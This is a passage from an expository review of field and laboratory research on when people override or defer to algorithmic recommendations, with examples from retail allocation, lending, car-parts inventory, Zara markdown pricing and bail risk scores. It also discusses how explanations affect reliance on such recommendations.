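The comparison is hard to interpret because the models differed in more than readability. The machine-learning model also had more data. Suppose the 16 handbags were sold during a promotion that has since ended. The allocator knows this, but the three-week average doesn't account for promotions, so she is right to overrule it. The machine-learning model does take promotions into account and may need no correction. She would then accept its advice more often because she can recognise good advice. Better data could also raise sales directly, even if the allocators treated both models alike.

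DeStefano and colleagues partly answer this objection by describing the two models as similar in performance. Brown also reports that overruling the readable model led to worse results when the models performed similarly, which suggests that these overrides did more harm than good. But two models with the same average performance can make errors in different situations. A three-week average will tend to be wrong just after a promotion or before a holiday, and experienced staff can learn to expect that. Some of the extra overrides of the readable model were therefore probably justified, even if there were too many in total.

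The colleagues' involvement is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because it could raise acceptance even if opacity had no effect. Two experiments summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal *Management Science*, make this plausible. Greiner and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate Airbnb prices and found that they took more advice from an algorithm when its description mentioned human expertise. The effect was strongest among people on fixed pay. Liu and colleagues (2023) found that drivers on a ride-sharing platform were less likely to follow its recommended locations when other drivers' actions contradicted the advice.

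In a passage quoted by Brown, DeStefano and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of peer involvement and a model that nobody could interrogate. They do not claim to have separated the two influences. To separate them, Tapestry would have needed four groups, with a readable and an unreadable model each presented with and without backing from peers. The experiment therefore shows that staff will accept a model they can't read, but it is weaker evidence that readability itself puts them off.

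A laboratory experiment removes both problems by using the same algorithm throughout. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had online participants run an imaginary bread shop and decide how many loaves to order each day without knowing demand. In 30 of the rounds, participants made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's recommendation and chose between the two. Daily demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for some participants and between 50 and 950 for others. The information they received about the algorithm also varied. The table shows the share of rounds in which they adopted its recommendation.

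| What participants learned about the algorithm | All | Steady demand | Erratic demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only general information about AI | 45.2% | 40.1% | 50.1% |
| Why it recommends what it does | 46.5% | 41.7% | 50.8% |
| How it calculates, step by step | 39.9% | 29.9% | 46.1% |
| Both why and how | 35.7% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| Its total profit so far, next to their own | 48.2% | 41.2% | 54.8% |

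Participants who saw the calculation adopted the advice less often than those who knew nothing specific. Altintas and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for demand and earlier trust in AI, showing the steps alone reduced adoption by about seven percentage points and showing both explanations reduced it by about nine, although the first figure falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They attribute this to "computational overconfidence", in which people who see how a quantity is calculated come to think they can calculate a better one. But only 52 of 609 participants earned more than the algorithm would have, and on average participants could have earned about 10% more by always following it.

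This supports the overconfidence explanation from Tapestry, though overconfidence plays a smaller role than the original comparison might suggest. Explaining the algorithm's purpose did no harm, so the problem is showing people a procedure they think they can improve. Trust and reliance also differed again in this experiment. Participants facing erratic demand followed the algorithm more but rated their trust in it lower afterwards (3.8 on a seven-point scale, against 4.8 among those with steady demand).

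### Contradictory reasons in loan recommendations

Showing the algorithm's reasons had a different result in lending. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. They gave the evaluators either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either showed or hid the algorithm's rationale. In all four combinations, the evaluator and the algorithm together did better than either alone, even though the algorithm was already highly accurate.

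Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains the result in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Following the algorithm was sensible in most cases, and the gains came from the few in which evaluators corrected a mistake. Showing them the rationale did not make them disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more selective and more often correct.

The evaluators did best when they responded to what Wang and colleagues call algorithm self-contradiction. Lu describes this as an inconsistency among the factors the algorithm highlights, or between its signals and the case. In an invented example, the algorithm recommends rejecting two loan applicants. For the first, a shopkeeper, it highlights six years at the same address, a rising income and no missed repayments, all of which normally suggest a safe borrower. For the second, it highlights two missed repayments and growing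 debts. An evaluator may feel inclined to approve both applicants, but only the shopkeeper's file contains a sign that the algorithm has made a mistake. The sign isn't proof, since some combination of ordinary facts could still predict default. But in the experiment, evaluators who acted on such signs were more likely to disagree with the algorithm when it was wrong.

Simple arithmetic shows why selecting the right cases matters more than how often people disagree. Suppose an evaluator works through 1,000 applications and overrides the algorithm first where the warning signs are strongest:

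| Overrides | Correct | Wrong | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 most suspicious cases | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| The next 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| The next 40 | 10 | 30 | −20 |

In an invented example, an evaluator who stops after 40 overrides adds 20 correct decisions, but one who continues to 120 adds none. This fits Wang and colleagues' findings that the amount of disagreement had a large, nonlinear effect on the benefit of working together, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. The example also shows how the rationale can help without increasing disagreement. If an evaluator who can't see the rationale also makes 40 overrides but gets only 22 right, the net gain is four correct decisions instead of 20.

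Wang and colleagues also found that differences in how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not by themselves improve the outcome. This fits the earlier point that a different view of the same facts is a weak reason to override the algorithm.

The benefit was mostly fewer wrongful rejections, in which a lender turns away someone who would have repaid. According to Lu, the evaluators reduced these without significantly increasing approvals that ended in default. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference. Wrongful rejections also matter because they harm the applicant as well as the lender.

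Staff at both Tapestry and the lender could inspect the reasons for a recommendation, but with opposite results. One likely cause is that only the lender's reasons were specific to each case. Tapestry's three-week average applied the same formula to every product, so allocators could always find something to argue with but had few clues about which recommendations were bad. The loan rationale changed from applicant to applicant, and its contradictions marked particular cases as suspicious. Wang and colleagues did not randomly assign contradictory rationales, so some contradictions may have appeared in applications that were unusual in other ways. That would complicate the explanation, but an evaluator could still use a contradiction as a warning.

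### When reasons hide an error

People can often find the error in a recommendation by looking at the case itself, and an explanation may then make the error harder to find. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments with 3,800 participants. They varied how they presented a model but kept its advice the same.

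In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Most had help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. Depending on the participant, the model used two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and its multipliers were visible or hidden. Another group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predicted prices.

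Participants practised on ten apartments, learning what each had sold for, and then estimated the prices of twelve more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. A model that adds the same amount for every bathroom will overvalue an apartment with more bathrooms than it needs, and anyone who notices the odd layout can correct for the error.

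Participants who saw the multipliers of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its ordinary predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, although following them more closely would have improved their accuracy. Participants who could see a model's multipliers were also less likely to correct its mistakes on the two odd apartments. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to match typical American homes, gave much the same results.

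Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the multipliers distracted people from the apartment. In their last experiment, they tested this by showing some participants a note that pointed out the unusual layout. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing inside the model practically disappeared. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the multipliers corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Deciding first may therefore help people notice an oddity, although this compares separate experiments, not randomly assigned groups. Too much information can also lead people to override recommendations more often. The business school IESE reports that this happened with managers at the clothing chain Zara who had too many pricing recommendations to deal with.

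The note about the unusual layout solved most of the problem without giving any information about multipliers or how the model had reached its price. An organisation could produce such notes even for a completely opaque model, because it only has to check whether the case resembles the model's training cases.

### Persuasive explanations from a language model

The explanations discussed so far describe a formula or a set of influential factors. A language model can write several fluent paragraphs supporting whatever it recommends, and people react differently to those. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. Some worked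 without AI, while others received a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail each entry, with or without a written rationale.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports results from a newer version of the paper, in which Lane and colleagues compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Recommendations without reasons improved decisions. When the AI added a rationale, evaluators followed its recommendations more often, especially recommendations to reject an entry, but their decisions were no better than without AI. They rejected more entries that the panel thought should have advanced, and they overrode mistaken recommendations less often. Lane and colleagues think the evaluators read the persuasive text and stopped checking for themselves.

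This effect on adoption is the opposite of the one at the bread shop. Showing people a calculation made them more willing to compete with the algorithm, while giving them a well-written argument made them more willing to agree with it. Neither helped them choose the right cases to override. An organisation that judges explanations by how often staff accept the advice would therefore conclude that the argument worked and the calculation failed.

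GPT-4 is several generations old. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but its arguments for them might also be more persuasive. The expert panel is an imperfect standard too, since nobody yet knows which rejected projects would have succeeded. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports similar concerns from a study in Nature Medicine. Primary care physicians and members of the public judged medical images, and the study found that explanations could sometimes do more harm than good.

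### Showing people how past decisions turned out

Outcome feedback lets people learn how often the AI is right, even if they still don't know why it disagrees. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared feedback with explanations in two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants. Participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date.

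Participants first predicted each couple's decision on their own, using the partners' ages, race, interests and ratings of each other. They then saw the AI's prediction for the same couples and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that most affected the model's predictions in general, and some saw a chart of the factors for that particular couple. In each group, half the participants learned what the couple had decided after every revised prediction.

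Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice, a standard measure in research on how people use advice:

weight of advice = (first prediction − final prediction) / (first prediction − AI's prediction)

If someone starts at 40%, sees the AI's answer of 80% and moves to 50%, the weight is (40 − 50) / (40 − 80), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they fully adopted its answer. The table gives the effect of each addition in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

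| Addition to the AI's prediction | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.16 to 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Chart of factors that matter in general | 0.01 to 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.26 |
| Chart of factors for this couple | 0.00 to 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.30 |

Feedback raised reliance in both experiments. The charts may have raised it too, but the effect was smaller and depended on how Ahn and colleagues treated predictions that were already close to the AI's. Giving people both brought no additional benefit.

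None of this made participants much more accurate, even though the AI was better at the task than they were on average. The weight of advice goes up when people move towards the AI, whether it is right or wrong about the couple. The movements were also small. Someone who starts 20 points away from the AI and gives its advice a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.4 ends up two points closer to it than they otherwise would. People can't learn much about when the AI is wrong from feedback on ten couples, and may not even learn whether it is better than they are. If an AI is right 75% of the time and a person 65%, with independent errors, the AI will do no better than the person in about 40% of runs of ten cases.

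Running totals had a weaker effect in the bread shop. Participants who saw the algorithm's profit next to their own adopted its advice in 48.2% of rounds, not significantly more than the 45.2% among those who knew nothing specific about it. They did adopt it more often than participants who saw how it worked. Altintas and colleagues recruited the profit group four months after the others, so comparisons with that group are slightly less reliable than the rest.

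People may also need feedback on their own performance. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* also summarises an online hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024), with 744 people as workers and 754 as managers. When the managers received feedback on how well they had hired, the share who handed the decision to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50%. Making the algorithm transparent had little effect. Dargnies and colleagues conclude that the managers had overestimated their own skill. Explaining the algorithm does not correct that error, which DeStefano and colleagues also describe at Tapestry.

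However, the managers were choosing whether to delegate, not which individual recommendations to reject. Feedback on average skill can help a person see that they should override less often, but it can't identify the shopkeeper whose loan the algorithm should have approved. Feedback is also slow in real lending, because a loan may take years to go bad, and it never covers the applicants the lender rejected.

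### Choosing not to see the reasons

An explanation has no effect if nobody reads it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let people choose whether to see one. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, describes how 2,512 online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and considered real requests for $10,000 from unemployed borrowers. In each pair of borrowers, an AI had put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could choose whether to see that prediction and whether to see the factors behind it.

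Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Their pay affected both choices. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

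To test whether participants simply found explanations tedious, Chan replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones. The difference between the two pay groups almost disappeared. The participants who stood to gain from repayment seem to have avoided finding out whether the AI had penalised a borrower for race or sex, because if it had, they would have had to choose between their bonus and a fair decision.

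They had reason to expect the explanation to make the decision harder. When it showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 points more likely to move towards dividing the money equally. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy had not changed, so they were objecting to how it had reached its answer rather than to the forecast itself. The four outcomes in the first section do not capture this objection, because they count an override as corrective only if the AI's answer was wrong. A lender that cares about discrimination needs its staff to see the AI's reasons, even if seeing them does not make forecasts more accurate.

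Other participants could reduce the earnings of loan officers who had accepted a biased recommendation for the sake of repayment, and they imposed 51% higher penalties on those who had chosen not to view the explanation. Chan's results suggest that a lender should not expect staff to find discrimination if it pays them for repayment and lets them skip the explanations. The lender could require staff to view the explanations or give an independent auditor access to them, whether or not the law requires it to give applicants reasons.

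### When explanations do help

The best field evidence in favour of explanations again comes from lending. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang worked with a large microloan company in Asia and varied how much information evaluators had about each applicant and whether they saw an explanation from the machine. Evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both extensive information and the explanation. The combination also reduced gender bias.

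Lu and Zhang started from psychological theories that distinguish quick, automatic judgement from slow, deliberate thought, and asked what would prompt an evaluator to think deliberately. They argue that evaluators who had both the explanation and the detailed file became more engaged, reconsidered their first view, and noticed connections in the data that they had overlooked. This seems to conflict with the apartment experiments, in which more information made people miss errors. But the apartment models showed people the same multipliers for every apartment, and the participants were members of the public paid a flat $2.50. The loan evaluators did this work for a living and could check the points raised in the explanation against a detailed file. The law-school and fact-checking experiments in the first section fit this account, because people there were also helped by material they could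 check for themselves.

An explanation can also show whether the person's private information matters. Chan's second experiment tests this use on its own. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. They could pay to learn whether the gap was the reason for the label. Before they knew anything else, the answer was worth little, since most people would assume the borrower had lost a job and take the gap as a bad sign anyway.

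Participants then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation much more valuable:

| Reason for the "high risk" label | What a participant who knows about the certificate should do |
|---|---|
| The gap in employment | Discount the label, because the AI treated a harmless gap as a warning |
| Something else, such as existing debts | Keep taking the label seriously |

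Without the explanation, the participant knows a reassuring fact but can't tell whether it answers the AI's concern. Hart, the nurse in Henderson, was in the same position with the dialysis catheter.

After learning about the certificate, participants offered 25.6% less for the explanation, perhaps because they felt they now had the answer. The amount rose by 23.7% once Chan guided them through the reasoning. People who have information the AI lacks may therefore be the least inclined to ask for its reasons, although they have the most to gain from them. Brief training can partly correct this.

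## What overrides cost and earn in companies

Staff who have information that the AI lacks can reject its recommendation or correct the forecasts behind it. In two field experiments in the US car-parts trade, rejecting recommendations lowered profit on average, while correcting the forecasts raised it.

### Keeping parts that the software would remove

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment with a retailer whose merchants decide which replacement parts each store carries. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) explains why this is hard. Each car model has about 30,000 parts, and most fit no other model. A customer whose car has broken down won't wait for an order, so a store that lacks the part loses the sale. But stocking everything would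 fill the shelves with parts that rarely sell.

The retailer therefore built a tool that flagged weak-selling parts for removal from particular stores. It forecast demand from local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history. The merchants rejected more than half of the proposed removals. They could see which parts the tool had flagged, but George Mason University's account does not mention the tool giving reasons.

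An ordinary sales record can't show what such an override costs, because once a merchant keeps a part, nobody sees what the store would have earned without it. Kesavan and Kushwaha obtained this comparison, called the counterfactual, by overruling the merchants in randomly chosen stores. For 12 months, the retailer followed the merchant's decision on each part in the comparison in about 85% of stores and removed the part from the rest. Because the stores were chosen at random, a consistent difference in profit between the two groups must come from the override.

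Profit here means the margin on a part's sales minus the cost of holding it in stock, which the retailer put at 25% of the purchase price per year. Suppose a water pump costs the store $40 and sells for $70. Holding it costs $10 a year, so the store must sell at least one every three years to break even.

The overrides reduced profit on the parts in the trial by 5.77%. They raised profit by more than 23% on parts in their growth stage (those new to the market), but the vast majority of parts were mature or declining, and the merchants' overrides lost money on those. There is stronger statistical evidence for the gain on new parts than for the overall loss. The gain was significant at the 1% level in every robustness check, while the overall loss was significant only at the 10% level in most of them.

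A new part has no sales history for the tool to use, but merchants can ask the suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealers buy its replacement parts from the manufacturers, so a manufacturer can see demand for a part before an independent retailer has sold any. Merchants told the researchers that they exchanged such information with suppliers all the time. The tool already has a long record for a part that has sold for ten years, so a supplier's information adds less.

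*How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, an FM Magazine article by the researchers, describes a separate study of stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer, which found a similar pattern in company records. Managers overrode the model in about 48% of decisions. They probably shouldn't have done so in 38% of all decisions, which means roughly one override in five was justified. In another 10% of decisions, they followed the model when they could possibly have improved on it. Their judgement was more valuable for new products and products with volatile demand.

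Kesavan and Kushwaha calculate profit separately for each part. Their figure leaves out the later sales lost when a customer finds the shelf empty and takes all their business to a competitor, and this omission would make removals look better than they are. It also leaves out the hours merchants spend reviewing flags, which would overstate the benefit of the overrides.

### Changing the forecast instead

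*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports the later experiment, in which merchants at a car-parts chain intervened at an earlier step. They could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm then used to make its decisions, so they could see and correct one intermediate step of the system's reasoning.

The experiment covered 17,476 parts and 24 merchants, according to the web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele. The algorithm used its own forecast for one group of parts, while merchants could adjust the forecast first for the other group. The groups had similar margins, stock levels and shares of new products beforehand, so the profit on the automated parts is an estimate of what the other parts would have earned without merchants' involvement. Allowing adjustments raised profit by 4.92% on average.

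| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The decision to remove a part | The demand forecast |
| Comparison | The same part in different stores | Different parts, with and without merchants' adjustments |
| Average effect of merchants on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Where merchants helped most | New parts | High-margin parts, new parts and parts from large suppliers |
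| Where merchants did harm | Mature and declining parts | Some low-margin parts |

"High-margin" in this experiment refers to a part's total margin in the previous year (units sold times margin per unit), so a cheap part that sells in large numbers can qualify. The top tenth of parts by this measure produced about two-thirds of the total gain, and the top fifth produced 97%. Merchants' adjustments reduced profit in the third and fourth tenths from the bottom. The chain could have kept nearly all the gain, and saved much of the merchants' time, if they had reviewed only the top fifth of parts. The 4.92% excludes that saving because it measures profit on the parts, not the cost of reviewing them.

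Merchants' adjustments cut the average squared error of forecasts for new parts by about 60%. For established parts, the adjustments hardly changed average accuracy but still raised profit on the high-margin ones. They tended to improve the forecasts for valuable parts, and the apparent deterioration among low-margin parts cost little. An organisation that judged its merchants only by average forecast accuracy would have missed most of this benefit.

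### Why correcting an input might work better

A merchant can adjust a forecast slightly, but she can only accept or reject a recommendation. Suppose the tool forecasts that a store will sell one water pump every five years and flags the pump for removal. The supplier tells the merchant that the pump is failing about 25% more often than expected. If she rejects the removal, the pump stays on the shelf and loses money, since one sale every four years is still too few. If she raises the forecast by 25% instead, the tool still removes the pump. It would keep the pump if the supplier expected demand to double and she raised the forecast to match. Adjusting the forecast therefore changes the decision only when her information is strong enough to justify it.

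Correcting an input also divides the work sensibly. The merchant estimates demand, because she may know something new about it, and the algorithm weighs demand against the cost of holding stock. Flicker (2025), summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, developed a method based on this division. It corrects a manager's forecast for bias and calculates the order from the result. In eight experiments, the method did better than both the managers' own orders and the algorithms Flicker used for comparison.

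The wording of the request matters too. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares asking people for their own forecast with asking how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it hasn't used. Suppose past sales point to demand of 100 units, and a supplier's tip justifies adding 20. A merchant who forecasts from scratch might think past sales point to only 85, add 20 and answer 105. Compared with the algorithm's 100, her answer makes the tip seem to justify adding only 5. If she reports the adjustment alone, she answers 20, and her misjudgement of past sales doesn't affect the answer. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove, for simplified models of forecasting, that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions because of random error in human judgement.

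Even so, adjusting a forecast adds errors as well as information. Kesavan and colleagues separate the two with a standard formula. If *e* is the algorithm's error and *h* is the human adjustment, then

variance(*e* + *h*) = variance(*e*) + variance(*h*) + 2 × covariance(*e*, *h*)

The covariance is negative when people tend to raise forecasts that were too low and lower those that were too high. The adjustments reduce the variance of the error only if this covariance is negative and its size exceeds half of variance(*h*).

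In an invented example, an algorithm's forecast is 10 units too low for one part and 10 too high for another, so the average squared error is 100. A merchant with a good tip about the first part raises its forecast by 8, which cuts the error to 2. She also raises the second forecast by 4 on a hunch, which increases the error to 14. The squared errors are now 4 and 196, which still average 100, so the bad adjustment has cancelled the entire benefit of the good one despite being half its size.

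Kesavan and colleagues found that the merchants' adjustments added 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance term subtracted 4,130, so the merchants' information outweighed the errors they introduced. Other forecasters have done less well. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while large downward ones typically helped.

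### Whether the two trials really disagree

The contrast between −5.77% and +4.92% may be due as much to which parts were studied as to how merchants intervened. The 2020 trial covered parts that the tool had already identified as poor performers. Merchants could override the tool only by keeping these parts, and the possible gain from keeping a slow seller is small. The 2025 trial also included the retail chain's most valuable parts, which accounted for most of the benefit. On low-margin parts, which are the most comparable to those in the 2020 trial, merchants' overrides again did little good and sometimes did harm.

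The percentages also measure different effects. The 2020 figure is the effect of carrying out merchants' overrides instead of ignoring them, while the 2025 figure is the effect of allowing merchants to intervene and includes parts whose forecasts they left alone. Merchants changed the forecasts for about four in five established parts, so the better result did not come from intervening less often. The changes averaged between 13% and 17%, a much milder intervention than reversing a decision.

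In both trials, merchants raised profit on new parts, whether they rejected the software's output or changed its input, presumably because they had information the software lacked. To measure how much the method matters, a retailer would have to let merchants reject decisions about some randomly chosen parts and adjust forecasts for others. Neither trial did this, so the advantage of correcting inputs is plausible but unproven.

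### Markdown prices at Zara

Overrides can also go wrong because people pursue a different goal from the one the software was designed for. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied this at the Spanish fashion chain Zara, where country managers set prices during each end-of-season clearance sale. The sale lasts about 10 to 12 weeks, and managers can cut prices every week but cannot raise them.

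Before Zara introduced its pricing software, managers mainly used a rule of thumb. They divided the remaining stock by last week's sales, and if the stock would outlast the sale, they cut the price. Suppose a country has 600 unsold tops, sells 50 a week at €15, and has eight weeks of the sale left. The stock would last 12 weeks, so a manager following the rule would cut the price. At €15, the shops would sell 400 tops and take in €6,000. If they had to cut the price to €9 to sell all 600, they would take in €5,400, which is €600 less.

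The new system forecast demand and calculated the prices that would bring in the most revenue, even if some stock stayed unsold. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then extended it to other countries but left the final decision to the managers, whose pay rose with the revenue they generated. In the winter sale of 2010, managers in countries where Zara owned the shops followed 61.0% of the recommended prices. Franchise managers, who worked for separate companies, followed only 46.4%. When managers departed from the recommendations, they often cut a price that the system had recommended leaving alone.

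Managers could not see how the system had arrived at a price, but they could see its revenue forecast, which it recalculated if they entered a different price. In the invented example, a manager who typed in €9 would have seen the predicted loss of €600 before confirming the cut. The screen also prominently displayed the stock and sales figures from the old weekly reports, and managers apparently kept responding to them. The probability that a manager departed from the system's price rose by about one percentage point for each extra week that the stock would last. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that visible piles of stock influenced managers more than a revenue forecast did.

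Workload pushed some managers in the same direction. Zara priced its products in categories, such as all basic tops at €14.95, and managers had to make a pricing decision for each category every week. If a manager let two categories reach the same price, Zara's rules kept them together for the rest of the sale, so the manager had one fewer decision to make each remaining week. The system often earned more by keeping prices different. In countries with Zara's own shops, managers were 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the system's recommendation for each extra category in a product group, from an average of 39%.

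By contrast, each extra category made franchise managers about 1.5 points less likely to depart from the recommendation, though the evidence for this is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the own-shop managers, who set prices together at headquarters, may have wanted to prove their worth to their colleagues when the work became harder. Franchise managers had no such colleagues to impress and may have found it easier to rely on the system. This explanation is a conjecture, but the opposite results mean that overload does not always lead people to override more.

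### Showing managers their revenue

Zara changed the screen twice to try to direct managers' attention to revenue. In summer 2011, it added a score from 0 to 100 for the revenue from the sale so far, as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at regular prices. This had no significant effect on adherence. A manager who sees a score of 55 in week six knows what it measures but can't tell whether it is good.

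In summer 2012, Zara began showing managers their own score for the same week of the previous year beside the current one. This made scores easy to interpret, because a manager with a 55 could compare it with last year's 60. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own shops. The largest change was a 15-point rise among the quarter of managers who had followed the system least. Among the quarter who had followed it most, adherence fell by nearly five points. Some of this convergence would have happened anyway, because managers with unusually low or high adherence in one period tend to be nearer the average in the next, but that can't explain the rise in the overall average.

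The comparison with Zara's own shops is imperfect because Zara changed every manager's screen at the same time. The managers of those shops had helped to design the changes and may have responded to them too, in which case the estimate understates the effect. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call these results preliminary.

The score gave managers feedback on outcomes, but it did not show what the recommended prices would have earned. A manager with a disappointing score could not tell whether a particular override had been a mistake or whether the cause was something else, such as the weather or the season's designs. The new screen may have worked mainly by reminding managers that their goal was revenue, without teaching them which recommendations to reject.

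Most of the study measures how often managers departed from the recommended price, treating that price as the best available. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who departed more often earned less revenue. This is weak evidence that the departures caused the loss, since a poor season would both reduce revenue and tempt managers to cut prices. The 2008 pilot is better evidence, although it covered only two countries. Revenue is also an incomplete measure of success, because it leaves out two effects of deeper price cuts: they free shop space by clearing old stock, but they can also teach customers to wait for the next sale.

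### Drivers and shop owners with their own interests

Zara's managers earned more when the company did, but the interests of the ride-hailing drivers studied by Liu and colleagues may differ from the platform's. These drivers were less likely to go where the platform's algorithm recommended if other drivers were doing something else. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* reports that they were also less likely to follow advice that conflicted with their own experience of a place at that time of day. In the editors' account, drivers tested the advice against this outside evidence, not against any reasons from the algorithm.

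A driver's own experience and other drivers' movements can each be useful or misleading. A driver who found three passengers quickly outside a station last Friday has a very small sample, while the platform has records of far more trips. But the driver may also have noticed that the station entrance is now closed. Other drivers' movements could reflect such local knowledge or just a shared habit. Allocators at Tapestry, the fashion company, also considered their colleagues' views, but those colleagues had endorsed the algorithm.

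These findings show when drivers refused the advice, but not whether refusing cost them money. An override might also help the driver and hurt the platform. For example, if a platform sends cars to a quiet suburb to shorten waiting times, a driver who stays in the centre may earn more while the platform's service gets worse.

The study in FM Magazine found a conflict of this kind at a car-parts retailer. The retailer also supplied independently owned shops, whose owners were more careful with their cash and suspected that the model was a way to sell them more stock. When managers overrode the model, they reduced the recommended stock 7% of the time for the retailer's own shops and 37% of the time for the independent ones. The researchers found that the reductions for independent shops were often worse decisions, because the missing parts would probably have sold. The managers may have understood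 the demand for those parts and still given the owners what they wanted.

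## Judges who overrule risk scores in bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest. Like Zara's managers, judges can overrule the software, and often do.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where the judge receives a short report on each defendant. The report gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, along with a recommendation to release or detain. It also lists facts that don't affect the scores, such as the details of the charge and whether the defendant has a telephone. In a sample report, the defendant scored 5 for missing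 court and 4 for a new arrest, and the algorithm recommended release with regular visits to a pretrial officer. The officer wanted harsher treatment because the defendant posed a threat to others, showed signs of mental illness and was already on release for similar charges. Judges generally decide from the report before the hearing, which takes place by video and usually lasts less than five minutes.

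The algorithm gives points for facts such as earlier convictions, pending charges and age at first arrest, adds them up and sorts the totals into six bands. Judges learn this simple system in training and can redo the sum. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* reproduces a similar checklist that Kentucky used between 2011 and 2013, in which 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. But Pilar Weiss, who campaigns for criminal justice reform, told The Intercept (2020) that risk assessment has become a secret process in many places.

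A judge can know how a risk score is calculated and still have no reason that fits the particular defendant. Suppose a woman missed two court dates because she was in hospital. The judge can see how many points the formula adds for missed dates, but those points reflect how past defendants who missed dates behaved on average. The judge cannot tell from the formula whether the points should count against someone who was ill. Judges in Kentucky had even less information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how a pretrial officer told them the risk level over the phone but not the points, so a defendant with 6 points and one with 13 were both reported as "moderate".

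### Misconduct that nobody can observe

To find out whether overrides help, researchers need to know what would have happened without them. Court records show whether a released defendant returned to court and avoided a new arrest, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released, since someone in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime outside.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants. The judge releases 80 and detains the other 20. Eight of the 80 (10%) commit misconduct. The table shows three possibilities for the 20 she detained.

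| Number of the 20 who would have committed misconduct | Misconduct rate if she had released all 100 | Effect of her overrides on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | Down 8 points |
| 2 | 10% | None |
| 0 | 8% | Up 2 points |

The court's records are identical in all three cases, so a researcher who estimates the algorithm's misconduct rate from the 80 released defendants will get 10% each time and conclude that the overrides made no difference. The researcher will miss the judge's skill in the first case and, in the last, that she jailed 20 people who would all have behaved.

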